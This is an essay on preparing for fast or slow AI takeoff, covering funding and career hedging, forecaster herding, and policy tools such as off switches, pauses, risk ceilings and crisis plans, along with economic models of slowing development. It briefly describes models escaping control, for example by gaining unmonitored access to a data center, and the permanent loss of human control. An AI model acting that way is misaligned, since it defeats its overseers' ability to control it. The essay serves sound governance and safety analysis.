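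Organizations that can change course may not need to specialize so early. They have a reason to lean toward fast-takeoff work now, because only a slow takeoff would give them time to switch. If organization A from the first example does only fast-takeoff work, it contributes 10 units in a fast takeoff. If takeoff instead lasts ten years and A needs the first year to notice and retrain, it can do slow-takeoff work for the other nine, contributing nine tenths of 8 units, or 7.2. Committing three quarters of its budget to fast-takeoff work and a quarter to slow-takeoff work would give only 7.5 units in a fast takeoff and 2 in a slow one.

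This works only if the slow-takeoff work can wait. A new regulator could perhaps start in the second year, but a university that had closed its doctoral program would need years to rebuild it. A also has to recognize that takeoff is slow, and the first months might look the same whether takeoff is fast or slow.

### Lobbying and coordination

Specialists have a reason to argue that their own scenario is likely, because their grants depend on it. They can do so sincerely, since people who find an intelligence explosion plausible are more likely to join an organization that prepares for one, and then work with colleagues who agree.

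The bias can also preserve the existing division of money. Suppose a funder averages the forecasts of five fast-takeoff specialists and one slow-takeoff specialist, and each exaggerates the chance of their own scenario by 10 percentage points. The average chance of a fast takeoff is then almost 7 points too high. In the earlier example of a funder with 100 units, that would move about 15 units to fast-takeoff work, which would pay for more fast-takeoff specialists.

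A partial remedy is to ask specialists only what their project would achieve if its scenario occurred, and to get the probability from someone else. But neutral forecasters are hard to find. Epoch takes no policy positions, but it owns AI shares, and both Epoch and METR can expect more demand for their work when AI is advancing quickly. Coefficient's short-timelines team has a similar interest in AI arriving early, so its budget shouldn't depend mainly on its own forecasts.

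Nobody assigns organizations to scenarios, so their separate decisions can leave one scenario with no work. If A and B both hear that fast takeoff is neglected and switch to it completely, they produce 12 units of fast-takeoff work and none for a slow takeoff. Organizations also compete for people. Resolution acknowledged that experienced researchers are scarce and that its recruiting may worsen the shortage for other new groups. Some organizations do coordinate. METR and Redwood run joint investigations, and Resolution talks to similar organizations and will pass on a small part of its grant to others.

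A large funder could coordinate the field by announcing how much it values each kind of work. If Coefficient said it valued a unit of fast-takeoff work twice as much as a unit of slow-takeoff work, A would earn more from fast work and B from slow, and neither would need to know the other's plans. Few people would have to agree on the figure, since according to lukeprog, most of the tens of billions of dollars that donors hope to spend on AI safety is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. Measuring a "unit" of safety work would be much harder in practice than in this example. But organizations would learn more from even a rough statement, such as a wish for more projects that could produce something usable within six weeks, than they do from the length of a grant.

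## Whether individuals should specialize or hedge

An organization can assign some staff to fast takeoff and the rest to slow takeoff, but a person who works on both has to divide their own time. The case for specializing in one scenario rests on three claims. One career is such a small share of the field's effort that it barely changes where extra work does the most good. The field can cover several scenarios even if each person works on only one. And people produce more when they go deep into one subject. If all three claims are true, people should multiply each scenario's probability by the good they could do in it, work on the scenario with the highest result, and leave the rest to others.

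### Testing the argument for specializing

Most people's careers are a tiny share of the field's total effort. *Doing good together*, 80,000 Hours' guide to coordination, uses a community of 3,000 dedicated people as an example. If returns are logarithmic, adding one person to a community of that size lowers the value of the next person's work by about 0.03%, so splitting a career between takeoff scenarios to avoid diminishing returns gains almost nothing.

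Some people direct a much larger share of the field's resources than most. In 2026, Coefficient Giving expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Those amounts are roughly 2 to 5% of what the thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give. A grantmaker should therefore balance grants between scenarios much as a funder would.

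The claim that the field covers the other scenarios is weaker. 80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach", in which people list their community's best opportunities, work out the ideal allocation of people across them, and move the community towards it. But it acknowledges that many worthwhile swaps between people won't happen. Nobody seems to have published even a rough count of the people working on each takeoff speed.

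An unbalanced field is not a reason for one person to hedge. If work on slow takeoff is short 500 people, someone who notices does the most good by working on it full time, because one person won't fill the gap. Because nobody coordinates the field, people have to look at what others are doing before they choose, but they don't have to find a job that nobody else would take. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone who takes a job that a colleague would have filled frees that colleague for something else.

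Whether specializing raises total output depends on the work. If output is proportional to time raised to the power 1.5, doubling the time nearly triples the output, and someone who splits a career equally between two scenarios produces 35% of a specialist's output in each, or 71% in total. If the exponent is 0.5, they produce 71% in each, so splitting is better when the scenarios matter equally. An exponent above 1 is plausible for research on a hard technical problem, while one below 1 fits subjects where a few weeks of reading teach most of what a person needs.

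80,000 Hours tentatively advises people to specialize more than they otherwise would, for example by training for several more years. It admits that its earlier advice to stay flexible encouraged people to go into consulting and software engineering instead of becoming experts. But parts of its guide date from 2017, and training for several years is riskier if AI may automate AI research before the training ends.

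Specializing in a skill is also different from specializing in a takeoff scenario. A computer security expert can spend ten years on one subject and still be useful whether takeoff is fast or slow.

### What hedging protects

Specialized skills may be worthless if the scenario they were meant for doesn't occur. Someone who cares only about expected impact already accounts for this risk when they multiply the impact of specializing by the scenario's probability, so treating it as a further reason to hedge would count it twice.

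A better reason to hedge is that people may learn more about takeoff before it starts. Suppose a person has five years to work, fast and slow takeoff are equally likely, and after one year it becomes clear which is coming. Spending that year on general skills and then specializing gives four years of useful work. Specializing at once gives five years if the choice is right and three if it is wrong and retraining takes a year, so the average is also four. Waiting is therefore better only if retraining takes more than a year. If no evidence arrives until takeoff is under way, the year spent waiting is lost.

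Morale also matters when choosing which scenario to prepare for. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* describes an exercise for people who drop everything to work on short timelines without the experience to contribute much. They write down the chance that AGI arrives in 2027, 2032 or 2042, make a plan for each date, and choose the plan with the highest probability times impact. The exercise would work equally well with takeoff lengths instead of dates. But one reader imagined someone who could do eight times as much good on long timelines but thought short ones seven times as likely. By following the exercise, that person would prepare for long timelines despite expecting short ones. If the resulting loss of morale made them more than 12.5% less productive, they would do better to plan for short timelines.

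In the interview with Wiblin, Toby Ord warned that uncertainty about timelines doesn't justify picking the most convenient one. Someone who enjoys their current job is similarly tempted to believe in the takeoff speed that makes it useful.

Hedging a livelihood is different from hedging impact. If one person's bet fails and a colleague's succeeds, the field still benefits, but the first person still needs an income. It can therefore make sense to aim all of one's work at a single scenario while keeping savings and a fallback job. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recommends "ABZ" planning, which means having a preferred plan, nearby alternatives and a safe fallback, according to SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026).

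The fallback also has to survive automation. According to a summary of his May 2026 interview, Todd favors skills that will be hard for AI to replace, such as complex physical work and dealing with people, and skills that make AI more useful. He expects pay in many jobs to rise while AI does part of the work, then fall once it does all of it. A three-month takeoff would leave little time for that rise and fall, and a few months' savings might be enough. In a ten-year takeoff, a person might have to live through both. So even someone who works only on fast takeoff should plan their finances for a slow one.

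Funders can take on some of the risk. BlueDot Impact took over Coefficient's career-transition program in September 2026 and offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, with decisions in 12 days on average, according to Manifund. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organizations, offers up to $500,000 and says it has supported 200 career changes. A funder that backs 200 people can accept 50 failed moves, whereas each person has only one career to risk.

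### What career advisers recommended in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people work on the transition to AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly develop by 2030. In the May 2026 80,000 Hours interview, Todd described three possibilities: AI companies could automate AI research within a couple of years, they could do so in the early 2030s, or progress could stall for several decades.

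Todd suggested that established people can concentrate on the earliest case, while younger people should generally aim for a somewhat later one. An official with ten years' experience might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Experience makes people more useful each year, but leverage falls as more people join the field. If another year would make someone 30% more useful while leverage fell by 20%, planning for a date one year later would still be slightly better, since 1.3 × 0.8 is 1.04. Forethought uses similar reasoning in advising people ready for direct work to favor shorter timelines than funders do.

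Ord thinks the field undervalues work that takes five years or more to have an effect. In *Broad timelines*, he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guessed that when someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after considering them. A commenter on *Broad timelines* gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated within five years. On those odds, the book would keep about half its expected value.

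All this advice is mainly about when AI arrives. A student who follows it doesn't know what to do differently if takeoff lasts three months instead of ten years.

### A student, an official and an engineer

To isolate the effect of takeoff speed, suppose takeoff starts in January 2030 no matter how long it lasts. In a ten-year takeoff, people can keep working long after that date, but AI may take over more and more of their work.

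In January 2028, the student can begin a research job or a five-year doctorate. Suppose the job produces 1 unit of useful work a year, and the doctorate produces 0.5 a year during study and 2 a year afterwards. In the last column, the value of human work falls steadily to zero over the ten years.

| | Three-month takeoff | Ten-year takeoff, human work keeps its value | Ten-year takeoff, human work loses its value |
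|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 2.3 units | 12 units | 7.0 units |
| Doctorate | 1.1 units | 16.5 units | 7.2 units |

The job is clearly better if takeoff lasts three months. A ten-year takeoff favors the doctorate, but only very slightly if AI gradually takes over research. These numbers are invented and don't account for anything the student might learn on the job that would raise output later.

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a doctorate usually trains people to lead research much better than independent research and engineering jobs do, and that research leaders are among the people the field most lacks. If humans keep choosing research directions for longer than they keep running experiments, the last column undervalues the doctorate. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who left a doctoral program in Germany, argues against doing one but accepts that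 it is right for some people.

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), an 80,000 Hours adviser argued that personal fit should matter more than timelines. The adviser also thought that, on very short timelines, starting a doctorate before checking for a direct route looked much more like a mistake. That is good advice for takeoff speed too, since applying for jobs first takes a few months and a doctorate takes years. Funding may also be harder to find, because the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds AI safety work, has paused its doctoral fellowship.

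**The official** is most valuable in a three-month takeoff if they are already in a relevant post when it starts, with emergency orders drafted and technical advisers they can reach that day. A foreign posting in early 2030 would lose most of that value. In a ten-year takeoff, missing the first few months matters much less. The official could spend years setting up a regulator and training successors, but the work would have to survive changes of government.

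The official has a better reason than the student to hedge. Suppose nobody else in the ministry is working on either scenario, the stakes are equal, returns are logarithmic and fast takeoff has a 30% chance. Under the rule for dividing a funder's budget, the official would then spend three weeks in every ten on emergency plans and seven on slower reforms. Much of what the official needs to know, such as who can sign an order and which laws already apply, is useful for both.

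An engineer at an AI company already has access to unreleased models, which outsiders would lack in a three-month takeoff. For that scenario, the best choice is probably to join the company's safety or security team well before 2030. In a ten-year takeoff, outside testers and regulators would need people who know how AI companies work, so leaving the company could be better.

If the company won't allow a transfer, the engineer who stays to improve its models could bring takeoff forward or make it faster, and so might do more harm than good whether takeoff is fast or slow. The engineer's salary and savings may also depend on the company. Selling shares when the rules allow would hedge that financial risk without changing the engineer's work.

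### Where people are scarce

Many hard-to-fill jobs are useful at either takeoff speed, so people who suit them may not need to choose. Todd reported that many organizations in 80,000 Hours' surveys named operations, which includes management, hiring and accounting, as one of their biggest shortages. He also pointed to communications and policy. According to the interview's summary, METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them would take roughly four to eight years.

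Coefficient's AI teams argued in a 2026 recruiting appeal that there was a critical shortage of grantmakers. Their hiring rounds routinely ended with fewer hires than planned, and each missing hire usually delayed the grants that person would have directed by another year. Coefficient was also spending more time looking for founders to start new projects, which takes far more work per dollar than responding to applications.

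An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund questioned whether grantmakers are scarce, since the fund's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The evaluator also named five established organizations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient replied that some organizations want other funders, and that some extra grants would do too little good per dollar. But it added that its staff didn't have time to reconsider every grantee every few months, which supports the claim that grantmakers are scarce.

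It is less clear who can fill the gap. One Coefficient employee said the need was for people with perhaps six or more years' experience, while another said that generalist jobs often suit new graduates. But new graduates need managers, so the main shortage may be of experienced people. According to Manifund, Coefficient's careers page listed no open jobs by mid-October. Someone who had spent the summer preparing only for a job there would have needed a fallback, even if the field was still short of grantmakers.

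### When everyone follows the same forecasters

People who rely on the same forecast can leave a scenario uncovered even if the forecast is right. If 1,000 people accept a 60% chance of fast takeoff, the stakes are equal, and each person works on the more likely scenario, all 1,000 will work on fast takeoff. With logarithmic returns to work on each scenario, the best split would be 600 people on fast takeoff and 400 on slow.

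A field of 1,000 people could come close to a 600–400 split without a coordinator if each person chose at random, with a 60% chance of picking fast takeoff. The number working on fast takeoff would nearly always be between 550 and 650. The result would be better if the 400 people with the greatest comparative advantage in slow-takeoff work chose it, but they would have to know how they compare with everyone else.

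Copying can also make the forecast worse. 80,000 Hours warns about *information cascades*, in which people repeat opinions they heard from others and listeners mistake the repetition for new evidence. Suppose each person has independent evidence about takeoff speed that is right 70% of the time, and people announce their views one after another. If the first two say "fast", a third person whose evidence points to a slow takeoff should still say "fast", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one, and so should everyone after them. The group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however large it is. If 100 people each reported their own evidence before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never be wrong.

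Real forecasters share much of their evidence, so even a large group can't be that reliable. When 80,000 Hours changed its focus in 2025, it drew on sources including the forecasting site Metaculus, Epoch AI and people inside AI companies. Someone who checks Metaculus and Epoch and then reads 80,000 Hours may think three independent sources agree, when 80,000 Hours is partly repeating the other two. The commenter on *Broad timelines* who gave even odds of full automation within five years tries not to add to this problem. They usually state probabilities closer to the view they held before adjusting for what other experts think.

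Career advisers could make herding worse by giving everyone the same forecast, but they are also well placed to reduce it. Todd already recommends different timelines to people at different stages of their careers. Advisers could also ask clients which takeoff speed their plans depend on and publish the totals. They would need to update the totals often, because if 500 people all responded to the same old figure, they could overcorrect.

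## Policy proposals for sudden and for gradual takeoff

Governments usually learn how to regulate a dangerous technology by investigating its accidents and tightening the rules after each one. Suppose each revision takes two years and removes half of the remaining faults in the rules. A ten-year takeoff would allow five revisions, leaving about 3% of the original faults, but a three-month takeoff would allow none, so the rules in force at the start would have to be good enough.

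New laws are slow to take effect even when politicians want them. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models until August 2026. The US Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

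In a faster takeoff, a warning also has to come at a lower level of capability. Suppose some measure of dangerous capability doubles every year in a slow takeoff and every month in a fast one, and a government needs six weeks to respond. It can wait until AI reaches 92% of the dangerous level in the slow takeoff, but has to act at 38% in the fast one, when AI may still look fairly safe and many people will think the response premature. If takeoff is discontinuous, AI could jump past both levels in a single training run, so a rule would have to apply before the run starts.

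### Proposals for a fast takeoff

MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development across countries. An internationally coordinated halt would follow later. To use the switch, governments would need to know where large stocks of AI chips are, have legal authority to stop training, and be able to check that it has stopped. A government that doubts takeoff will be fast could still support building the switch, because having it doesn't commit anyone to a date for using it.

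A halt would have large drawbacks. The world would give up some benefits of more advanced AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could expose company secrets. Authoritarian governments might also misuse the powers a halt would give them.

One country could act without waiting for a treaty. In summer 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to start domestically. It argued that the government could already, with little setup time, require companies to slow down, though preparation would make a slowdown cheaper and more effective.

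| Proposal | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies could stockpile training data to use later |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to published safety research | Most of the extra time comes before AI is very dangerous |
| Lag on research models | Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors have to judge what counts as AI research |
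| Risk ceiling | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it at, say, 1% a month | The estimates are subjective and open to pressure |

Companies would have to publish the safety research because regulators can't easily tell it apart from work that makes AI more capable. A company that did capability research under the safety label would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors.

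The lag suits people who disagree about takeoff speed, because it slows development most if AI is rapidly improving AI. Someone who doubts this will happen should expect the rule to have little effect. The AI Futures Project prefers the risk ceiling if governments can run it well, because it rewards companies for being safer as well as slower. However, the ceiling needs more preparation, and a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power would be harder to abuse this way, because it would apply equally to all the leading companies.

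### Triggers, reporting and crisis plans

A *policy trigger* is a rule agreed in advance that takes effect when a stated capability or event is observed, so the political argument happens before the emergency. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives two possible triggers: AI completing software projects that take several weeks without help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would lead governments to reconsider plans that assume long timelines. But if a trigger only starts a review, that review could take up much of a three-month takeoff.

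The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company training it must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on extra safety duties. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but it is an imperfect guide to danger because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

A false alarm that stopped the whole AI industry would be very expensive, so a trigger could have several stages. Companies might have to report to the government weekly once half of AI research was automated. If measurements then showed a further acceleration, larger training runs might have to stop, and evidence that a company was losing control of its models might lead to a halt on all training runs. Each stage would need an expiry date, or a false alarm could leave emergency powers in place for years.

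Most of these triggers depend on information that only AI companies have. Annual assessments would find a change six months late on average, while monthly ones would find it about two weeks late. The RAND report recommends following several indicators in real time and having companies measure, in a standard format, how much of their research AI does. No company has much reason to go first, because the figures could attract regulators and help competitors. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for companies to publish information about the automation of their research, so that both officials and outside researchers can study it. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* also supports institutions that monitor AI capabilities, and argues that no one company should decide the pace of AI.

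A crisis plan sets out who will do what once a warning arrives. According to the AI Futures Project, companies might need one plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and another for catching a model as it tries to gain unmonitored access to a data center. A named person would have the authority to withdraw the model. The RAND report recommends that governments plan for sudden AI progress as they do for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. A government plan could include a draft order to stop training, a list of the data centers it covers, and the names of the people who can sign it. Governments would lose little by having such a plan if takeoff turned out to be slow.

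### Proposals for a slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, governments can use methods that already work for aircraft and medicines. Standards bodies define good practice, auditors check whether companies follow it, and companies report incidents so that others can avoid them. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent harm that no rule covers. These methods improve with use. A court case may take five years, but its outcome affects every company in the industry.

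These methods also depend on the capacity of the organizations that run them. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed US framework in which a federal center would test advanced models before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could proceed anyway. With enough staff and tools, the center might work well for years. In a fast takeoff, new models could arrive faster than the center could test them, and they could all be released untested.

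Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for the gradual approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Similarly, they expect hospitals, courts and power companies to adopt AI only as fast as they can test it, train people and change their rules, which would give society time to respond even if AI methods improve quickly.

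They conclude from this that governments should aim for *resilience*, the ability to limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. They want incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and more research on AI's actual effects. They also want defenses at the point where harm occurs. An AI model asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether the sender is a criminal, but an email filter can check for suspicious links. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would help against a biological attack, whether or not the attacker used AI.

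Some of these measures would be useful at either speed. Whistleblowers could reveal a fast takeoff that a company was hiding, and a hospital that can work without its computers is safer in any crisis. But other resilience measures take longer. Replacing the vulnerable software in a country's power grid could take a decade.

### What each side says against the other

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands makes the world more fragile. The restrictions fail once someone steals or copies a model, and by then few others have the experience to defend themselves. Strict controls also concentrate power in the companies allowed to continue and the government that controls them. If takeoff is slow, this damage may be worse than the danger the controls were meant to prevent.

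Supporters of a halting capacity can reply that a fast takeoff concentrates power anyway, because a company that reaches superintelligence months before anyone else would be very hard to regulate. They can also design the halting powers to expire and to cover all the leading companies. This answers the objection fairly well for a short domestic pause, but less well for an international halt, which might have to last for many years and would need inspectors with wide powers.

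People who expect a fast takeoff object that society can learn from a failure only if it survives. After a permanent loss of human control, liability couldn't compensate anyone, and no one could act on an incident report. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies and regulators won't hand important decisions to unreliable systems, so smaller failures will come first and people will keep control through many ordinary safeguards. They also argue that AI progress itself depends on real-world experience, which is slow to gain.

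This reply is weakest on AI research, because AI can speed up research inside an AI company before any hospital or court adopts the technology. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is evidence against a strict speed limit on AI research, but not against slow adoption elsewhere. Someone could therefore accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy and still want emergency powers over a few companies.

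The two approaches conflict over openness. An off switch works best when a few known companies have the strongest models. Narayanan and Kapoor favor competition and the open release of models, because these spread the means of defense. They accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one were possible.

### Which current measures could act in three months

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the voluntary accord, each company agrees to have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's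 preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

The economist Gan (2026) pointed out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the text contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. The text also does not require companies to publish their audit results. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to apply.

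The EU has stronger legal powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories two to fifteen days to do so, depending on the harm, which is fast enough for a three-month takeoff. But the Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a company could go through most of a fast takeoff using models it never sold in Europe.

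Two other measures are still proposals. In September, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress, which begins in January. The narrower ban would apply to the cause of a fast takeoff. It would need a precise threshold, because AI already does part of AI research and a complete ban would stop companies' everyday work.

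Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announced on November 30 that the agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

| Measure | Closer to which approach | What it could do in a three-month takeoff that began now |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Slow takeoff | Alert a company's own board, which could choose to stop |
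| EU AI Act | Slow takeoff, with one automatic trigger | Demand information and restrict sales in the EU, but not stop training in the US |
| Casar's narrower ban | Fast takeoff | Nothing, because it is not law |
| Manchester Compact | Mostly slow takeoff | Nothing formal, though the talks might help leaders contact each other |

Only the EU's powers are legally binding today, and none of the four gives a government a tested way to stop a takeoff inside an American company. If one began this month, the main ways to stop it would be a decision by the company or an improvised order from the US government. A few pages of planning beforehand could make such an order much more effective.

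### Models of slowing down

Gan published three papers in November 2026 that estimate how much slowing development would help. All three use a model in which a company divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Their baseline comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about the numbers. At full speed, going from Automated Coder to top-expert AI takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control.

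The danger in any month is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having the current model in use for a month, k is the danger of each unit of progress toward a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down adds months of exposure to h without reducing the total danger from progress, so it usually helps only if S grows enough in the extra time. If safety research had no effect, compute floors would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a lag on research models would raise it by about 17 points.

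The numbers also depend on these assumptions:

- Computing power doubles every six months, whatever the rules.
- At full speed, 50% of it goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety.
- With the same computing power, AI research is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start.
- Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability gains.
- A month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, and the knowledge keeps its value as AI improves.
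- The danger ends when takeoff does.

Gan chose the 8.3%, which nobody has measured, so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's figure for what its risk ceiling could achieve.

In this baseline, half of AI's capability gains come in the last three months. An 18-month takeoff could therefore begin with 15 fairly quiet months and end in an emergency, so governments might need crisis plans even if they don't expect a three-month takeoff.

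In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who promises to keep each company's monthly risk below about 1.6% and to delay no advance by more than a year, the assumed time a foreign rival would need to catch up. Without safety research, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a company's computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

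Gan also found a plan that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original schedule a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, the schedule needs only 12.5% of that power, and the rest can still be used for safety research. At the 69% level, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% in the baseline to 8%. But customers would get nothing for 30 months, and few companies or governments would accept that delay without very strong evidence of danger.

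In the paper that discusses the accord, Gan modeled three companies that each gain from finishing early but consider only their own share of the danger they add. They race through takeoff in 18 months. A common limit on capability research, set to maximize their joint profits, would stretch takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If a foreign rival meant they could delay by only a year, the best common limit would reduce the chance to 47%. If only one company slowed to the agreed rate, the chance would still be 57%. The White House accord wouldn't slow the race in this model, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

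In this model, if every company immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead and all would slow to the jointly chosen rate. So a model built around fast progress gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for openness. However, the result depends on complete and immediate publication, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings.

**Who should give up computing power for safety?** In the third paper, Gan compared taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers, mostly early in takeoff, reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers lost 11.5% of the services they would have received during takeoff. Taking it from customers sacrifices less than taking it from research, unless customers can't use the computing power that research frees once takeoff ends, or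 research uses more than about 64% of the total. Anthropic devoted at least 73% of its 2026 spending on computing power to things other than serving paying customers, which suggests that research should contribute.

### What changes in a 36-month takeoff

Gan repeated the main results of the first two papers with a takeoff that lasts 36 months at full speed.

| Result | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
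| Safety productivity below which no rule keeps both promises | 57% of the assumed level | 50% |
| Safety productivity at which a year of safety research first is enough | 69% | 59% |
| Customer services lost over five years under that plan | 13% | 43% |
| Length of takeoff under the common limit | 69 months | 84 months |
| Chance of catastrophe under the common limit | 6% | 4% |
| The same, with at most a year of delay | 47% | 43% |

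A longer takeoff makes both promises somewhat easier to keep, but the plan becomes much worse for customers, who wait 48 months for service instead of 30. Most conclusions stay qualitatively the same. A common rule still does far more than one company's restraint could, competition still explains most of the gap between racing and the common limit, and slowing down is still worthwhile only if safety research is productive. The length of takeoff matters little in the paper on who should pay, because a longer takeoff raises the cost of both sources.

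In one comparison in Gan's paper on ceilings, the effect of enforcing the ceiling reverses between the shorter and longer takeoffs. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, enforcement raises the chance of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points in the shorter takeoff, because companies spend much longer with dangerous models, but lowers it by 0.3 points in the longer one. A ceiling could therefore do harm in the faster case if governments overestimate how well safety research works.

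If safety knowledge keeps its value, the best time to start a pause is at the beginning of takeoff, whether takeoff lasts 18 or 36 months. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as AI improves, and stronger models triple the productivity of safety research, the best time is month 9 of an 18-month takeoff or month 26 of a 36-month one. This is closer to the view of the AI Futures Project, which thinks time is most valuable late in takeoff, when capable AI can help with safety. But a government that waits has to recognize the right moment, and in the baseline a company at full speed is already above the risk ceiling by month 13.

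The models are less informative about the fastest takeoffs. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, Gan found no strength of competition that would lead companies to put half of their computing power into capability research, as the baseline assumes. With competition as strong as in the baseline, a nine-month takeoff becomes a race in which companies put 95% of their computing power into that research and finish in seven months. A rough extrapolation from the paper on ceilings suggests that a three-month takeoff without any delay would leave time to halve the danger about once, but the ceiling requires nearly six halvings. At that speed, almost all the safety would have to come from work done beforehand or from stopping.

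The benefit of the common limit also depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for such a catastrophe, far below 75%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the limit reduces it to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Voters might not accept years of delay for the smaller gain.

### Asking for both kinds of policy

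Rules for fast and slow takeoff can strengthen each other. In Gan's model, requiring every company to put 25% of its computing power into safety reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54% if the companies keep racing. Safer companies speed up, which cancels part of the benefit. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers the chance to 4%. Safety standards suited to a slow takeoff may therefore achieve much more when combined with a limit on speed.

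Policies for sudden and gradual takeoff can also share institutions. An office that collects incident reports in normal times would already know whom to call in an emergency. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it well later. Like a testing institute, that capacity would help in a fast takeoff only if it was ready beforehand.

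Politicians have limited time for AI, so adding proposals to a bill can make it less likely to pass. Suppose a bill that requires companies to report automated research has a 40% chance of passing, and adding emergency powers cuts this to 20%. The larger bill is better only if the emergency powers are worth more than the reporting. If they are worth less, advocates should push for the reporting bill first, then use what companies report to argue for the powers. The risk is that takeoff starts before the second bill passes, when the government still lacks those powers.

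Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, warns that some proposals look good until someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario. Advocates could choose what to ask for by tracing each proposal week by week through a three-month takeoff and a ten-year one, noting who has to act, what they know at that point and what could stop them. A proposal that fails in one case may still be worth supporting, but advocates should not present it as protection against both.

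The hardest tradeoff is that advocates who warn of a sudden change may lose credibility if it doesn't come, and officials may then ignore them when slower problems need attention. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies have since trained many such models without a catastrophe, so opponents can call the request premature, even though the institute was urging caution, not predicting a disaster by a certain date.

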